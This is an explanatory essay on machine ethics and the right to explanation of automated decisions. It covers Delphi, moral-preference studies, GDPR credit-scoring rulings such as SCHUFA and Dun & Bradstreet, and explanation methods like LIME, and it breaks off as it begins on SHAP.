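Freedman and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and advise against using their weights in a real exchange. It is a better example of readable reasons than most. A hospital could tell an unmatched patient that no solution would have saved more people, and that a tie went to someone who drank less. But it could not explain why drinking should count, because the respondents' choices do not show whether they thought heavy drinkers deserved a kidney less or would benefit less from one.

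### Different answers on different days

Such surveys assume that people have settled preferences to report. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested that assumption by asking people the same questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They analysed answers from 52 people in the larger of their two studies. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, in shuffled order to make them harder to recognise.

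On three easy pairs of patients, people gave their own usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time. On three controversial pairs, they gave a different answer 12 to 14 per cent of the time. Only five of the 52 people answered all six pairs consistently. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause, because people took longer over answers that differed from their usual ones. They also changed their answers more often when their responses to other questions implied that they valued the two patients about equally.

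*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 404 people, reports similar results. Participants changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the question, and models were worst at predicting the people whose answers were least stable. Some participants came to rely on fewer features over the sessions, while others varied without any clear pattern. This matters for reflective equilibrium, which requires people to revise their intuitions. A system should presumably respect a change of mind that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but a record of choices does not show the cause.

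If people waver at random, this probably doesn't undermine the kidney weights much, because random changes would largely cancel out across 289 respondents. It would matter most for profiles that are nearly tied and for any system that claims to represent one particular person's values.

The formulas may also misdescribe how people decide. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation. Ten used thresholds or other non-linear rules, which a model that gives each feature a fixed weight cannot represent. Six were unsure of some judgements, and four changed their opinions during the interview. A simple weighted formula might still predict most of their choices, but it would not accurately describe their reasons.

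### Delphi

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presents Delphi, a neural network that gives a moral verdict on any everyday situation described in a sentence. This is a much broader task than kidney allocation, which involves a handful of features. Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. Members of the public sent the online demonstration more than four million queries.

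Delphi was trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million judgements made mostly by educated white crowdworkers in the United States. On examples it had not seen, its verdicts matched the crowdworkers' 92.8 per cent of the time. The language models GPT-3 and GPT-4, both long superseded, matched them 60.2 and 79.5 per cent of the time without being shown any examples. The test measures agreement with one group of people, and Delphi had been trained on judgements from the same collection.

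Some of those judgements were arguably not moral ones. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that the data mix moral verdicts with medical advice and religious prescriptions. Someone who asks "should I do my homework?" may be asking about their desires, their goals or the rules, and only the question about rules could be an ethical one. Delphi's developers reply that moral psychologists have found no coherent boundary between moral and social norms. Even if that is how people think, a bank would still want to know whether a practice was unjust or merely impolite.

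Delphi's failures quickly became public. The Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors easily got it to give racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. Delphi also judged that spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children was okay, but that spending $15 billion was wasteful. The website added a disclaimer within days and later required users to accept terms and conditions. An early version approved of genocide if it made everyone happy, and Singh points out that nobody can determine why, because the verdict isn't based on an explicit theory.

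*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, measures some of these biases. The researchers combined 38 statements of human rights with 213 social identities, as in "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of all the statements and about 6 per cent of those concerning socioeconomic status, most often when they described poor or homeless people. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" cut the overall figure to 0.2 per cent, so a small change of wording could reverse a verdict. The researchers take this as a sign that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as their prejudices. Further training on judgements about queries that Delphi had got wrong reduced the original 1.3 per cent to 0.7 per cent.

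The journal version also describes a hybrid system meant to make the reasoning readable. It breaks a situation such as "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good" into parts and has Delphi judge each one. It adds verdicts from ten written moral principles, including one against killing, and marks which verdicts contradict each other. An optimization program then finds the most consistent combination and draws the final verdict from it. A reader can see that "achieve a greater good" counted in favour and "mass genocide" against. But the judgements of the parts still come largely from Delphi, and the reader cannot see how the network reached them.

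### Testing language models on moral reasoning

General-purpose language models can now discuss moral questions at length, which Delphi could not. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should stop grading these models on whether they predict human verdicts. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would not be considered good at mathematics, because it would reproduce their mistakes.

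Researchers asked six models and members of the public to identify the morally relevant features of a story, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion, and say what further information would help. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs, without being asked whether they agreed with the verdicts. On 12 stories from published research, every model matched or outperformed the human respondents on every task. GPT-4o was the best at identifying relevant features, with a score that corresponds to winning about 58 per cent of comparisons with human answers.

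The published stories left out most of what didn't matter, which made the relevant facts easier to find. In a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues used 12 new stories that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than the human respondents at finding the relevant facts. The worst, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would win only about 41 per cent of comparisons with them. All six did about as well as people at attaching reasons to features and at drawing conclusions.

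These results call for some caution because the researchers had picked the best human answer to each story, which made the comparison harder for the models. The raters also did not prefer professional philosophers' answers to those of the public, so either the philosophers had no advantage on these stories or the raters could not recognise it. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the experiment is better evidence about how to test moral reasoning than about what current models can do. Its main lesson also applies to automated decisions, since a bank that gives a model three tidy facts about Ana has already decided what is relevant.

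A later section covers the separate question of whether the reasons a language model writes down are the ones that produced its answer.

### Moral calculations that take too long

Even a machine with perfect moral principles might not have time to apply them. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, explains the difficulty with a salad bar. If each ingredient tasted the same in every salad, you could judge the ingredients one at a time, and 30 ingredients would take 30 judgements. But pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes may be delicious separately and horrible together. To be certain of finding the best salad you would have to consider every combination, and 30 ingredients give

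$$2^{30} - 1 = 1{,}073{,}741{,}823$$

salads. At one per second, that takes about 34 years.

Moral choices can have the same structure. A care robot that has time for only some of 30 tasks faces as many combinations if the benefit of each task depends on which others it does. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. Trying every combination exceeds any such limit, because each extra task doubles the number of steps. For many such problems, including the salad problem, researchers know no method that is always fast and widely believe none exists.

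Stenseke examines problems in rule-based ethics, virtue ethics and consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes. Most are intractable, especially if the machine must find the best answer and not just a good one. Sources of difficulty include predicting consequences under uncertainty, anticipating what others will do and reasoning in expressive logics. For some problems, no algorithm can exist. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

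This worst-case result rules out a general guarantee that a machine will always find the morally best option in time. Kidney exchange with loops of three or more pairs is also intractable in this sense, yet real exchanges routinely solve it with well-designed software. The result is also no reason to prefer human judgement, since people can't check a billion combinations either. Designers have to settle for shortcuts, and a full account of such a machine's decision would have to include which options it never checked.

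### A robot that acts on reasons it can state

Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, propose building a system so that the reasons it gives are the ones it used to decide. Their example is a hospital robot that serves three patients and must sometimes recharge. When a patient calls, the robot has only the probability of each kind of request, which might be for a glass of water or for resuscitation.

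If a designer gives each outcome a value and has the robot maximize only the expected total, the robot might leave a dying patient in order to recharge for several emergencies predicted later. Baum and colleagues think people would not trust such a robot, so they add ranked moral principles that limit which actions are permissible. With complete information, the robot could discard the impermissible actions first and then choose the most useful of the rest.

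The robot has incomplete information, so it builds a network of arguments. For each possible situation and each principle that applies there, it records an argument for the permitted action. The argument's strength is the situation's probability multiplied by the principle's importance. The robot totals the strengths for each action, adds the action's expected usefulness, and picks the action with the highest score.

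Suppose the robot's battery is too low for it to answer a call and then get back to the charger. Invented numbers can illustrate how it would decide. There is a 10 per cent chance that the call is an emergency. If it is, a principle of importance 50 requires the robot to answer. Otherwise the request is minor, and a principle of importance 5 requires it to recharge. Answering has an expected usefulness of 1 and recharging 2.

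$$\text{answer: } 0.1 \times 50 + 1 = 6 \qquad\quad \text{recharge: } 0.9 \times 5 + 2 = 6.5$$

The robot recharges, and its stored arguments show exactly why. An appalled nurse could point to the 50 and demand a higher number. At 60, answering would score 7 and the robot would go to the patient.

The example also shows a drawback of the method. Baum and colleagues accept that they cannot guarantee that the robot will always attempt a rescue, because a likely but minor consideration can outweigh an unlikely but grave one. They say that dangerous systems such as autonomous weapons need stricter rules. They have not worked out how to turn the network of arguments into an explanation that a patient would find useful, and their paper reports no trial of a working robot. They add that if part of the system were a black box, someone might have to reconstruct the arguments afterwards, and the reconstruction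 could differ from the system's real reasons.

### Readable reasons or wide coverage

Baum and colleagues' robot can explain everything it does partly because it has only two options. Someone has to write the maxim for Singh's program and score the duties for GenEth. Delphi and the language models accept almost any situation described in plain words, but they rely on learned networks as opaque as the models that explainable AI was meant to explain.

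Combining the approaches helps, but it tends to move the opacity to another step. Singh suggests that machine learning might one day translate real situations into maxims, which Isabelle could then evaluate. If Ana's bank used such a system, she could read every step of the proof from the maxim to the verdict, but not why the network had described her as an applicant without a stable job rather than one who starts a permanent job next month.

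## What explanation is a person owed, in morality and in law?

A bank that recorded Ana's job wrongly could keep the mistake from her unless it owed her an explanation. Philosophers have offered several reasons why it might owe her one. What the bank would have to explain, when, and sometimes to whom depends on the reason. In two cases about credit scores, the EU's highest court has ruled on what the law requires.

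### Planning and speaking up for oneself

In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) argues that an opaque system can wrong people even when it is accurate and fair. Vaassen imagines that every application for a government job goes through an opaque program called GOV-1, which picks candidates more reliably than any other method. A student who wanted such a job would still not know whether to take another degree, gain work experience or find better referees. People can't prepare for decisions that affect their lives if they don't know what counts. Vaassen describes this as a threat to autonomy, the ability to shape one's life according to one's own goals.

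This argument calls for a causal explanation. On the account Vaassen uses, one thing causally explains another if changing the first, while leaving the other causes alone, goes with a change in the second or in its probability. Ana would have got her loan if she had had a stable job and everything else had stayed the same, so her lack of a stable job explains the refusal. She can know this without seeing the code, just as people know what a volume knob does without understanding the circuit. Ideally, she would know it before she applied, while she could still act on it.

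Knowing the cause of a decision can be useful even when the cause is beyond a person's control. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) gives the example of an insurer that rejects someone because of an existing illness. The applicant can't remove the illness, but can look for a different insurer or vote for a different healthcare system.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh grounds the right to explanation in informed self-advocacy, which includes both planning and arguing one's case to an institution. Arguing a case takes more than a list of causes. To argue that the bank should count the permanent job she starts next month, Ana would need to know the bank's rule about jobs and its purpose. Her argument is good if the rule is meant to predict whether she will have an income while she repays the loan, but weaker if the bank has simply found that people with a long record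 at one employer default less often.

Neither argument establishes how much effort a bank must put into explaining a decision. Taylor, following Vredenburgh, points out that it is easier to show that explanations are valuable than to show that people have a right to them. People have a right to an explanation only if its value justifies the burden on whoever has to provide it.

### Power that people can check

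Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, starts from power, the ability to shape other people's prospects and options when they can't do the same to you. To be justified, power must be used for good ends, through proper procedures, and by those with the right to exercise it. In Lazar's view, that right usually comes from authorisation by the people subject to the power.

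Lazar then argues that neither condition can hold in secret. Suppose a town's computer picks 1,000 litter constables at random, notifies each of them privately and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. You can't tell whether this person is a constable, so Lazar doubts that the order gives you any reason to obey. The town has failed to give the constables authority. More generally, citizens can't hold the powerful to rules if they can't find out whether the powerful are following them.

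It follows that an institution owes its explanation mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person affected by the decision. The community needs enough information for a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether the system as a whole is legitimate. This includes the system's rules, the data behind it, the people responsible for it, and how fragile its decisions are, for example whether the developers chose arbitrarily between equally good models that would have treated particular people differently. Lazar's example of a failure is Robodebt, an automated system that sent thousands of Australians demands to repay welfare benefits. A class action revealed that the system had averaged people's incomes in a way the government had no right to. An explanation of one letter might have exposed the averaging, but the rule itself was wrong, and everyone in whose name the government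 applied it had grounds for complaint.

An institution could largely satisfy Lazar's requirement without ever writing to Ana, as long as it could explain her refusal if someone called on it to do so. This makes the argument a good foundation for audits but a weaker one for an individual right to an explanation. It also fits a welfare agency better than a bank, because citizens authorise governments through elections and have no comparable way of authorising a lender. Lazar does apply it to companies, such as online platforms that remove suspected pirated material. These platforms remove too much in order to avoid legal liability, so in effect they rewrite copyright law without authorisation.

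### Trust after consent

Companies often say that people consented to the processing of their data by accepting the terms. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, agree that consent matters but argue that it commits companies to more than they might like, because consent is worth little unless people know what they are consenting to. A company that uses machine learning often can't say in advance which data its model will rely on or what it will infer from them, because the model is meant to discover this.

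Kim and Routledge treat consent as the start of a relationship of trust. A company that asks for consent to something it cannot fully describe is inviting people to trust that it will follow the rules, much as someone who makes a promise invites trust. People have good reason to accept only if the company is ready to answer for what happens later, which includes explaining its decisions after making them. The right to an explanation is therefore part of what makes the original consent adequate.

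One of the two rights that Kim and Routledge defend is the right to a remedial explanation, which belongs to people whom an automated decision has harmed or wronged. Their example is Jamie Hansson, who applied for an Apple Card in 2019 and received a credit limit one-twentieth of her husband's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs, Apple's partner, said it did not base decisions on factors like gender. Kim and Routledge think she should have been told how the system worked in general and which features had produced her limit.

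The right to an updating explanation does not depend on harm. For example, someone who has used a job-search site for a year may wonder what it has inferred about her and whether it has been hiding some vacancies from her. She needs to know this to decide whether to keep using the site.

Kim and Routledge's argument depends on consent, and they concede that the right to explanation loses much of its basis where a company is allowed to act without consent. A person who needs a loan and finds the same terms at every bank may also have little choice about accepting them. Vaassen's argument would protect that person better, because it applies regardless of consent.

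### Do people ask more of machines than of humans?

According to Vaassen, Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that a judge or a bureaucracy can be as complex and mysterious as an algorithm. Yet nobody asks for a record of what happened in a judge's brain. When an appointments committee tells a candidate that her references were unconvincing, it explains its decision by its beliefs and aims, without describing what happened in its members' brains. Alex London similarly noted that year that doctors use treatments whose mechanisms nobody fully understands. On this view, demanding full transparency from algorithms would be a double standard.

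The human standard is hard to apply to machines, however, because many philosophers deny that current algorithms have beliefs or aims. A model may therefore contain nothing that corresponds to finding a reference unconvincing. Vaassen avoids this problem by asking only for the causes that matter to the person affected. A committee that hides what it is looking for threatens a candidate's autonomy just as GOV-1 does, and both can meet Vaassen's demand without describing their inner workings.

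Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply that a double standard is justified, and that algorithms should sometimes be more transparent than people. Lazar's work gives one reason to agree. A biased judge affects the cases in one courtroom, but the chief executive of the company behind COMPAS, a program that informs decisions in American criminal courts, could change the outcome of cases in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness. A model's decisions are also easier to test than a person's. The bank can run Ana's application again with a stable job and see whether the decision changes, whereas a loan officer can only guess what they would have decided.

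It is a double standard to demand that every step of a model's calculation be intelligible, since people don't demand this of a human lender. But they do expect a human lender to name the facts that led to a refusal, so a bank that uses a model should name them too.

### Fair outcomes and proper consideration

Taylor doubts that explanation is the right thing to demand. People want explanations of automated decisions to check that the decisions are fair, protect their autonomy and judge whether a system harms society. A useful explanation must therefore identify what made a difference to the decision, in a form that suits the person's purpose. But some of these purposes seem to require reasons, which Taylor argues are difficult or impossible to extract from an opaque system. If nobody can provide the explanations that would justify a right to explanation, there may be no such right.

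Taylor proposes to evaluate automated systems mainly by their outcomes. A New York City law on automated hiring already relies partly on audits of this kind. Outcomes are often the better evidence about how a system treats groups, as Amazon found when it tested its CV-screening program. The same is often true of diffuse harms, such as the spread of conspiracy theories through video recommendations. But a lender could pass such an audit by treating every group fairly, even though a clerk had typed Ana's details into the wrong file. To find that error, Ana would need to know which facts about her the lender had used.

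*What we owe to decision-subjects* (2023), by David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl, argues that decision-makers owe people proper consideration, and that relying on an opaque system is objectionable when it prevents them from giving it. A bank that never asked about Ana's new job would have failed to give her proper consideration, even if it later explained its formula perfectly. Explanation still matters on this view, partly because the loan officer has to know what the model has considered before deciding whether anything is missing.

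### What the GDPR promises

The Dutch authority enforced the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, against Uber. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

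Article 15(1)(h) also gives people the right to receive, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, along with its significance and expected consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide the same information without waiting for a request.

None of these articles contains a right to an "explanation". The word appears in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, which is not legally binding. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the right therefore did not exist. As Kim and Routledge summarise the argument, an explanation can describe how a system works in general or why it reached a particular decision, and the second kind is possible only after the decision. Wachter and colleagues read the binding articles as requiring only a general description in advance. They also inferred from the drafting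 history that legislators had moved the right to an explanation out of the binding text. On this reading, if Ana's bank told her before she applied that it considers jobs, debts and credit histories, it would owe her no further explanation after refusing her.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that this reading was too rigid. They thought that the articles, interpreted flexibly and in light of human rights law, included a right to an explanation after a decision. National courts did not always go that far. Górski (2026) reports in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that an Amsterdam appeal court required a company to disclose only the weights its system gave to each factor across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view.

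### SCHUFA and the score that counted as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 on 7 December 2023 (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a private German company that sells banks and other businesses predictions of whether people will pay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to the claimant, OQ (CJEU, 2023), after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase some entries she believed were wrong.

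SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to list the factors in the calculation or their weights, calling them trade secrets. It also said that it merely supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. In October 2018, OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

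The CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, perform or end a contract. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly enough to include a credit score expressed as a probability. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low, so the score significantly affected OQ, the loan applicant, even though the refusal came from a different company than the one that produced the score.

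The CJEU also explained that, on a narrower reading, SCHUFA would not have to reveal its logic because it would have made no decision. The bank might have made one, but it generally would not have the logic to reveal. Two companies could thus divide up a decision so that nobody had to explain it. Under the CJEU's reading, such scoring is prohibited unless an exception in Article 22 applies, whether or not the person objects.

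Ana's right to know the logic behind her score depends largely on how strongly the lender relies on the score. If her loan officer refuses nearly everyone whose score is too low, the officer's signature on the letter makes little difference. If the officer often overrides the score, calculating it may not count as a decision, and Article 15(1)(h) may not give Ana that right.

### Dun & Bradstreet and the meaning of "meaningful"

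In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to tell CK about the logic involved in the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from having to say more than it already had.

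The agency gave CK a score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough to show her how the agency had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused to do so because it considered that the agency had met its obligation. The agency had provided nothing new since the ruling, and CK had to sue again.

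The Vienna court that heard this second case found something worse than vagueness. The information that CK had received suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the profile behind the refusal apparently rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who listed what the agency should disclose at a minimum:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
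- the mathematical formula
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether its account was true. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all this.

On 27 February 2025 the CJEU largely ended the dispute over whether the right exists. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it produced. It reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision whose reasons they don't understand. The non-binding recital helped support this conclusion, but the right now rests on a binding article.

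The CJEU compared translations of the GDPR to decide what "meaningful" requires. The information must be useful in the Dutch version and relevant in the Romanian, while the Spanish and Polish versions put more weight on its importance. The CJEU treated these meanings as complementary. A company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, even if the calculation is complex. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so that the person can understand which of their data the company used.

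The judgment requires the company to disclose less than the expert recommended. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies Article 15(1)(h), because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The CJEU suggested that a national court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Ana would need no algebra to understand a letter from her bank saying that a stable job would have raised her score from 30 to the required 60, but that lower debt alone would have raised it only to 40.

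CK could not easily check the explanation, though, and the Vienna court's main worry was that a company can invent an explanation if people can't verify it. The CJEU dealt with this indirectly, through people's separate right to see the personal data a company holds about them, including profiles it generated. CK could therefore demand the profile used to refuse her, and the agency would then have to explain why that profile differed from the result it had given her. This helps someone who already has two conflicting documents more than someone who has only a single plausible letter.

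### Who decides what is a trade secret?

The CJEU also ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or expose other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR requires this weighing in each case and so does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

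This takes the final decision away from the company, which has an interest in the answer, and lets an independent body compare the explanation with the actual procedure. But someone still has to bring a complaint, and the authority needs enough expertise to understand what it receives. The process can also take years. In CK's case, more than five years passed between the ruling in her favour and the CJEU's judgment, which only interpreted EU law and sent the dispute back to Vienna for a decision.

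### What followed in Austria

Twelve days after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about the ruling. In September 2025 it applied the case law to KSV1870, another credit agency. According to noyb, the campaign group behind the complaint, the authority found that KSV1870 had made prohibited automated decisions and had not been transparent enough about them. It ordered the agency to explain its credit rating comprehensibly.

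datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the authority also prohibited the agency from calculating and passing on scores about the complainant for use in automated decisions unless the complainant consents. As reported, the ban protects only the complainant, so others may have to file their own complaints.

In another Austrian case, a credit agency denied making any automated decisions. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the court disagreed, because other companies relied substantially on the agency's scores, and required the agency to explain the procedures it had actually applied. The denial closely resembles SCHUFA's original defence, which the CJEU had already rejected.

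### Newer European rules

If Ana lives in the EU, she will soon be able to rely on a more specific law, the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), when automated processing helps a lender assess a consumer's creditworthiness, the consumer can demand a clear and comprehensible explanation. It must cover the logic and risks of the processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision. The consumer may also give their own point of view.

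Górski points out that this right applies more widely than Article 22 of the GDPR. It covers any assessment that involves automated processing, so a lender can't avoid it by having a person make the final decision. The directive also limits lenders to relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, which gives applicants a standard to compare the explanation with. But it uses much the same language about "logic" as the GDPR, and Górski thinks it remains unclear how much detail a lender owes, which could be anything from a list of the data used to a full account of the calculation.

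Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, creates another right. It covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of system that the act classifies as high-risk. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Like the directive, this article covers decisions in which a human played a real part, so it could help someone whose manager dismissed them on a program's advice, where the GDPR might not.

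The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide one, so Górski concludes that it does not apply to consumer credit. The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its provisions, including this right, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, on which Article 86 depends.

### Rules outside the EU

The United Kingdom has generally allowed solely automated decisions since February 2026, when new rules replaced a general prohibition. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation that makes a significant decision this way must still tell the person about it and let them comment, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Because these protections apply after the decision rather than before it, people depend more on understanding what happened.

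American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them, whether a person or a model made the decision. The lender does not have to explain how or why a reason counted against the applicant. Ana's letter could therefore cite her employment without mentioning that she needed 60 points or that a stable job would have been enough.

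California's rules go further. From January 2027, businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions must notify people beforehand, offer many of them a way to opt out, and on request explain the logic of the technology and how they used its output. Australia's requirement, which takes effect in December 2026, is much weaker. Organisations must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in automated decisions and what kinds of decisions these are. An applicant like Ana could learn from such a policy that software had a part in her refusal, but not why she was refused.

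### Explanation or justification?

Górski argues that companies could comply with all these European rights and still leave people no better off. A lender can give a customer a model's weights, or a chart from a standard explanation tool, and claim to have been transparent. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction". Developers designed these tools to find faults in their own models, and customers can't do much with the results.

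The evidence for this includes research by Górski and colleagues in which lawyers looked at the output of common explanation tools. Some of the tools highlighted the passages of a text that had most influenced a model's classification. The lawyers were unsure what to make of the highlighting because they were used to facts, evidence and arguments. In a similar study on tax law, lawyers found the explanations completely unlike the material they normally worked with. These studies show that the tools suit lawyers badly, but they are less direct evidence about borrowers, who may want something simpler than a legal argument.

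Górski's alternative uses a distinction from the philosophy of science. The context of discovery is how someone actually arrives at a conclusion, and the context of justification is how they defend it. Intuition or mood may influence a judge, but the judge has to defend the result with facts, law and argument. A judge who relies on an expert can't simply write that the expert has decided the case. In Górski's view, a bank that relies on a score should likewise have to set out the facts, the applicable legal and contractual rules, and an argument connecting them to the refusal.

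Ana would find this more useful than a chart. Suppose the bank wrote that its policy requires borrowers to have a secure income for the length of the loan, that its records show that she has no permanent job, and that the law allows it to consider income. She could reply that she starts a permanent job next month. She could also dispute whether the policy was reasonable, which a list of weights would not help her do.

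But Górski may undervalue technical explanations. In one of the paper's examples, an applicant learns that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had been 50 or younger. The applicant can't become younger, but now has evidence of age discrimination. A bank asked only for a justification would be unlikely to mention age, because its lawyers would look for the most defensible reason. Górski suggests that a language model might eventually help write such justifications, but acknowledges that these models sometimes invent facts.

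Justification can therefore add to a causal explanation but can't safely replace it. The CJEU's requirement that the company describe what it "actually applied" guards against such a replacement, at least where someone can check the description. Dun & Bradstreet could easily have defended giving CK's data equal weight, but it apparently didn't weight the data equally in the profile that lost her the contract.

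## How do the main explanation methods work?

A company may have to tell people what it "actually applied" to their data, but if its model is opaque, its own staff may not know. Suppose Ana's bank replaces its formula with a neural network that gives exactly the same eight scores. Staff can enter an applicant's details and read the score, but they can no longer see how it is calculated. LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactual explanations can still help, because all four rely only on changing the input and observing the output. The old formula makes it possible to check by hand the explanation Ana would get from each method.

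### LIME

A complicated model may be nearly linear for cases close to Ana's, just as a curved road looks straight over a few metres. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) on this idea.

The software invents cases by changing some of Ana's recorded facts at random, and runs the bank's model on each one. It gives a case more weight the more it resembles Ana's. Then it fits a linear model, which awards a fixed number of points for each feature, to the weighted scores. The points in this stand-in are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

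$$\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here *x* is Ana, *f* is the bank's model, *g* is a possible stand-in and *z* is an invented case. The sum measures how badly *g* matches *f*. The weight π falls as the distance *D* from Ana grows, and σ sets how fast. The last term, Ω, penalises complicated stand-ins. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to cap the number of features in an explanation.

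Ana's scorer has only eight possible cases, so sampling is unnecessary. With all eight weighted equally, the best linear fit starts at 12.5 and adds 45 for a stable job, 25 for low debt and 10 for a long history. This is the same simplified summary that gave the right outcome for all eight kinds of applicant but the wrong scores. The 45 is the average of the 60 points a job adds for someone with low debt and the 30 it adds for someone with high debt. For Ana, the fit predicts 12.5 + 10 = 22.5, while the scorer gives her 30.

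Giving more weight to cases that closely resemble Ana's improves the match. For example, if each difference from Ana's case divides a case's weight by four, a case with two differences counts one sixteenth as much as Ana's own.

| Weight of a case with one difference | Start | Stable job | Low debt | Long history | Prediction for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 12.5 | 45 | 25 | 10 | 22.5 |
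| 1/4 | 18.8 | 36 | 16 | 10 | 28.8 |
| 1/9 | 19.7 | 33 | 13 | 10 | 29.7 |
| close to 0 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

As the weighting favors applicants more similar to Ana, the numbers approach the true effect of changing one thing about her, which is 30 points for a job and 10 for low debt. But the stand-in becomes less accurate for everyone else. With a weight of 1/4, it predicts 80.8 for an applicant with all three advantages, who actually scores 100. It also predicts that a job and low debt together would bring Ana 52 more points, when they would bring her 70. No setting of σ is right for every purpose, and Ana would not know which one the bank had used.

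Ribeiro and colleagues showed how LIME can help developers, using a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program classified 94 per cent of new posts correctly, but LIME revealed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The problem did not show in the accuracy figure, but anyone who read a few explanations could see it. A rough approximation of the model is good enough for developers looking for something odd in it, but Ana needs the right numbers for her own case.

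### SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used his method to divide a model's output among its features, and called the result SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

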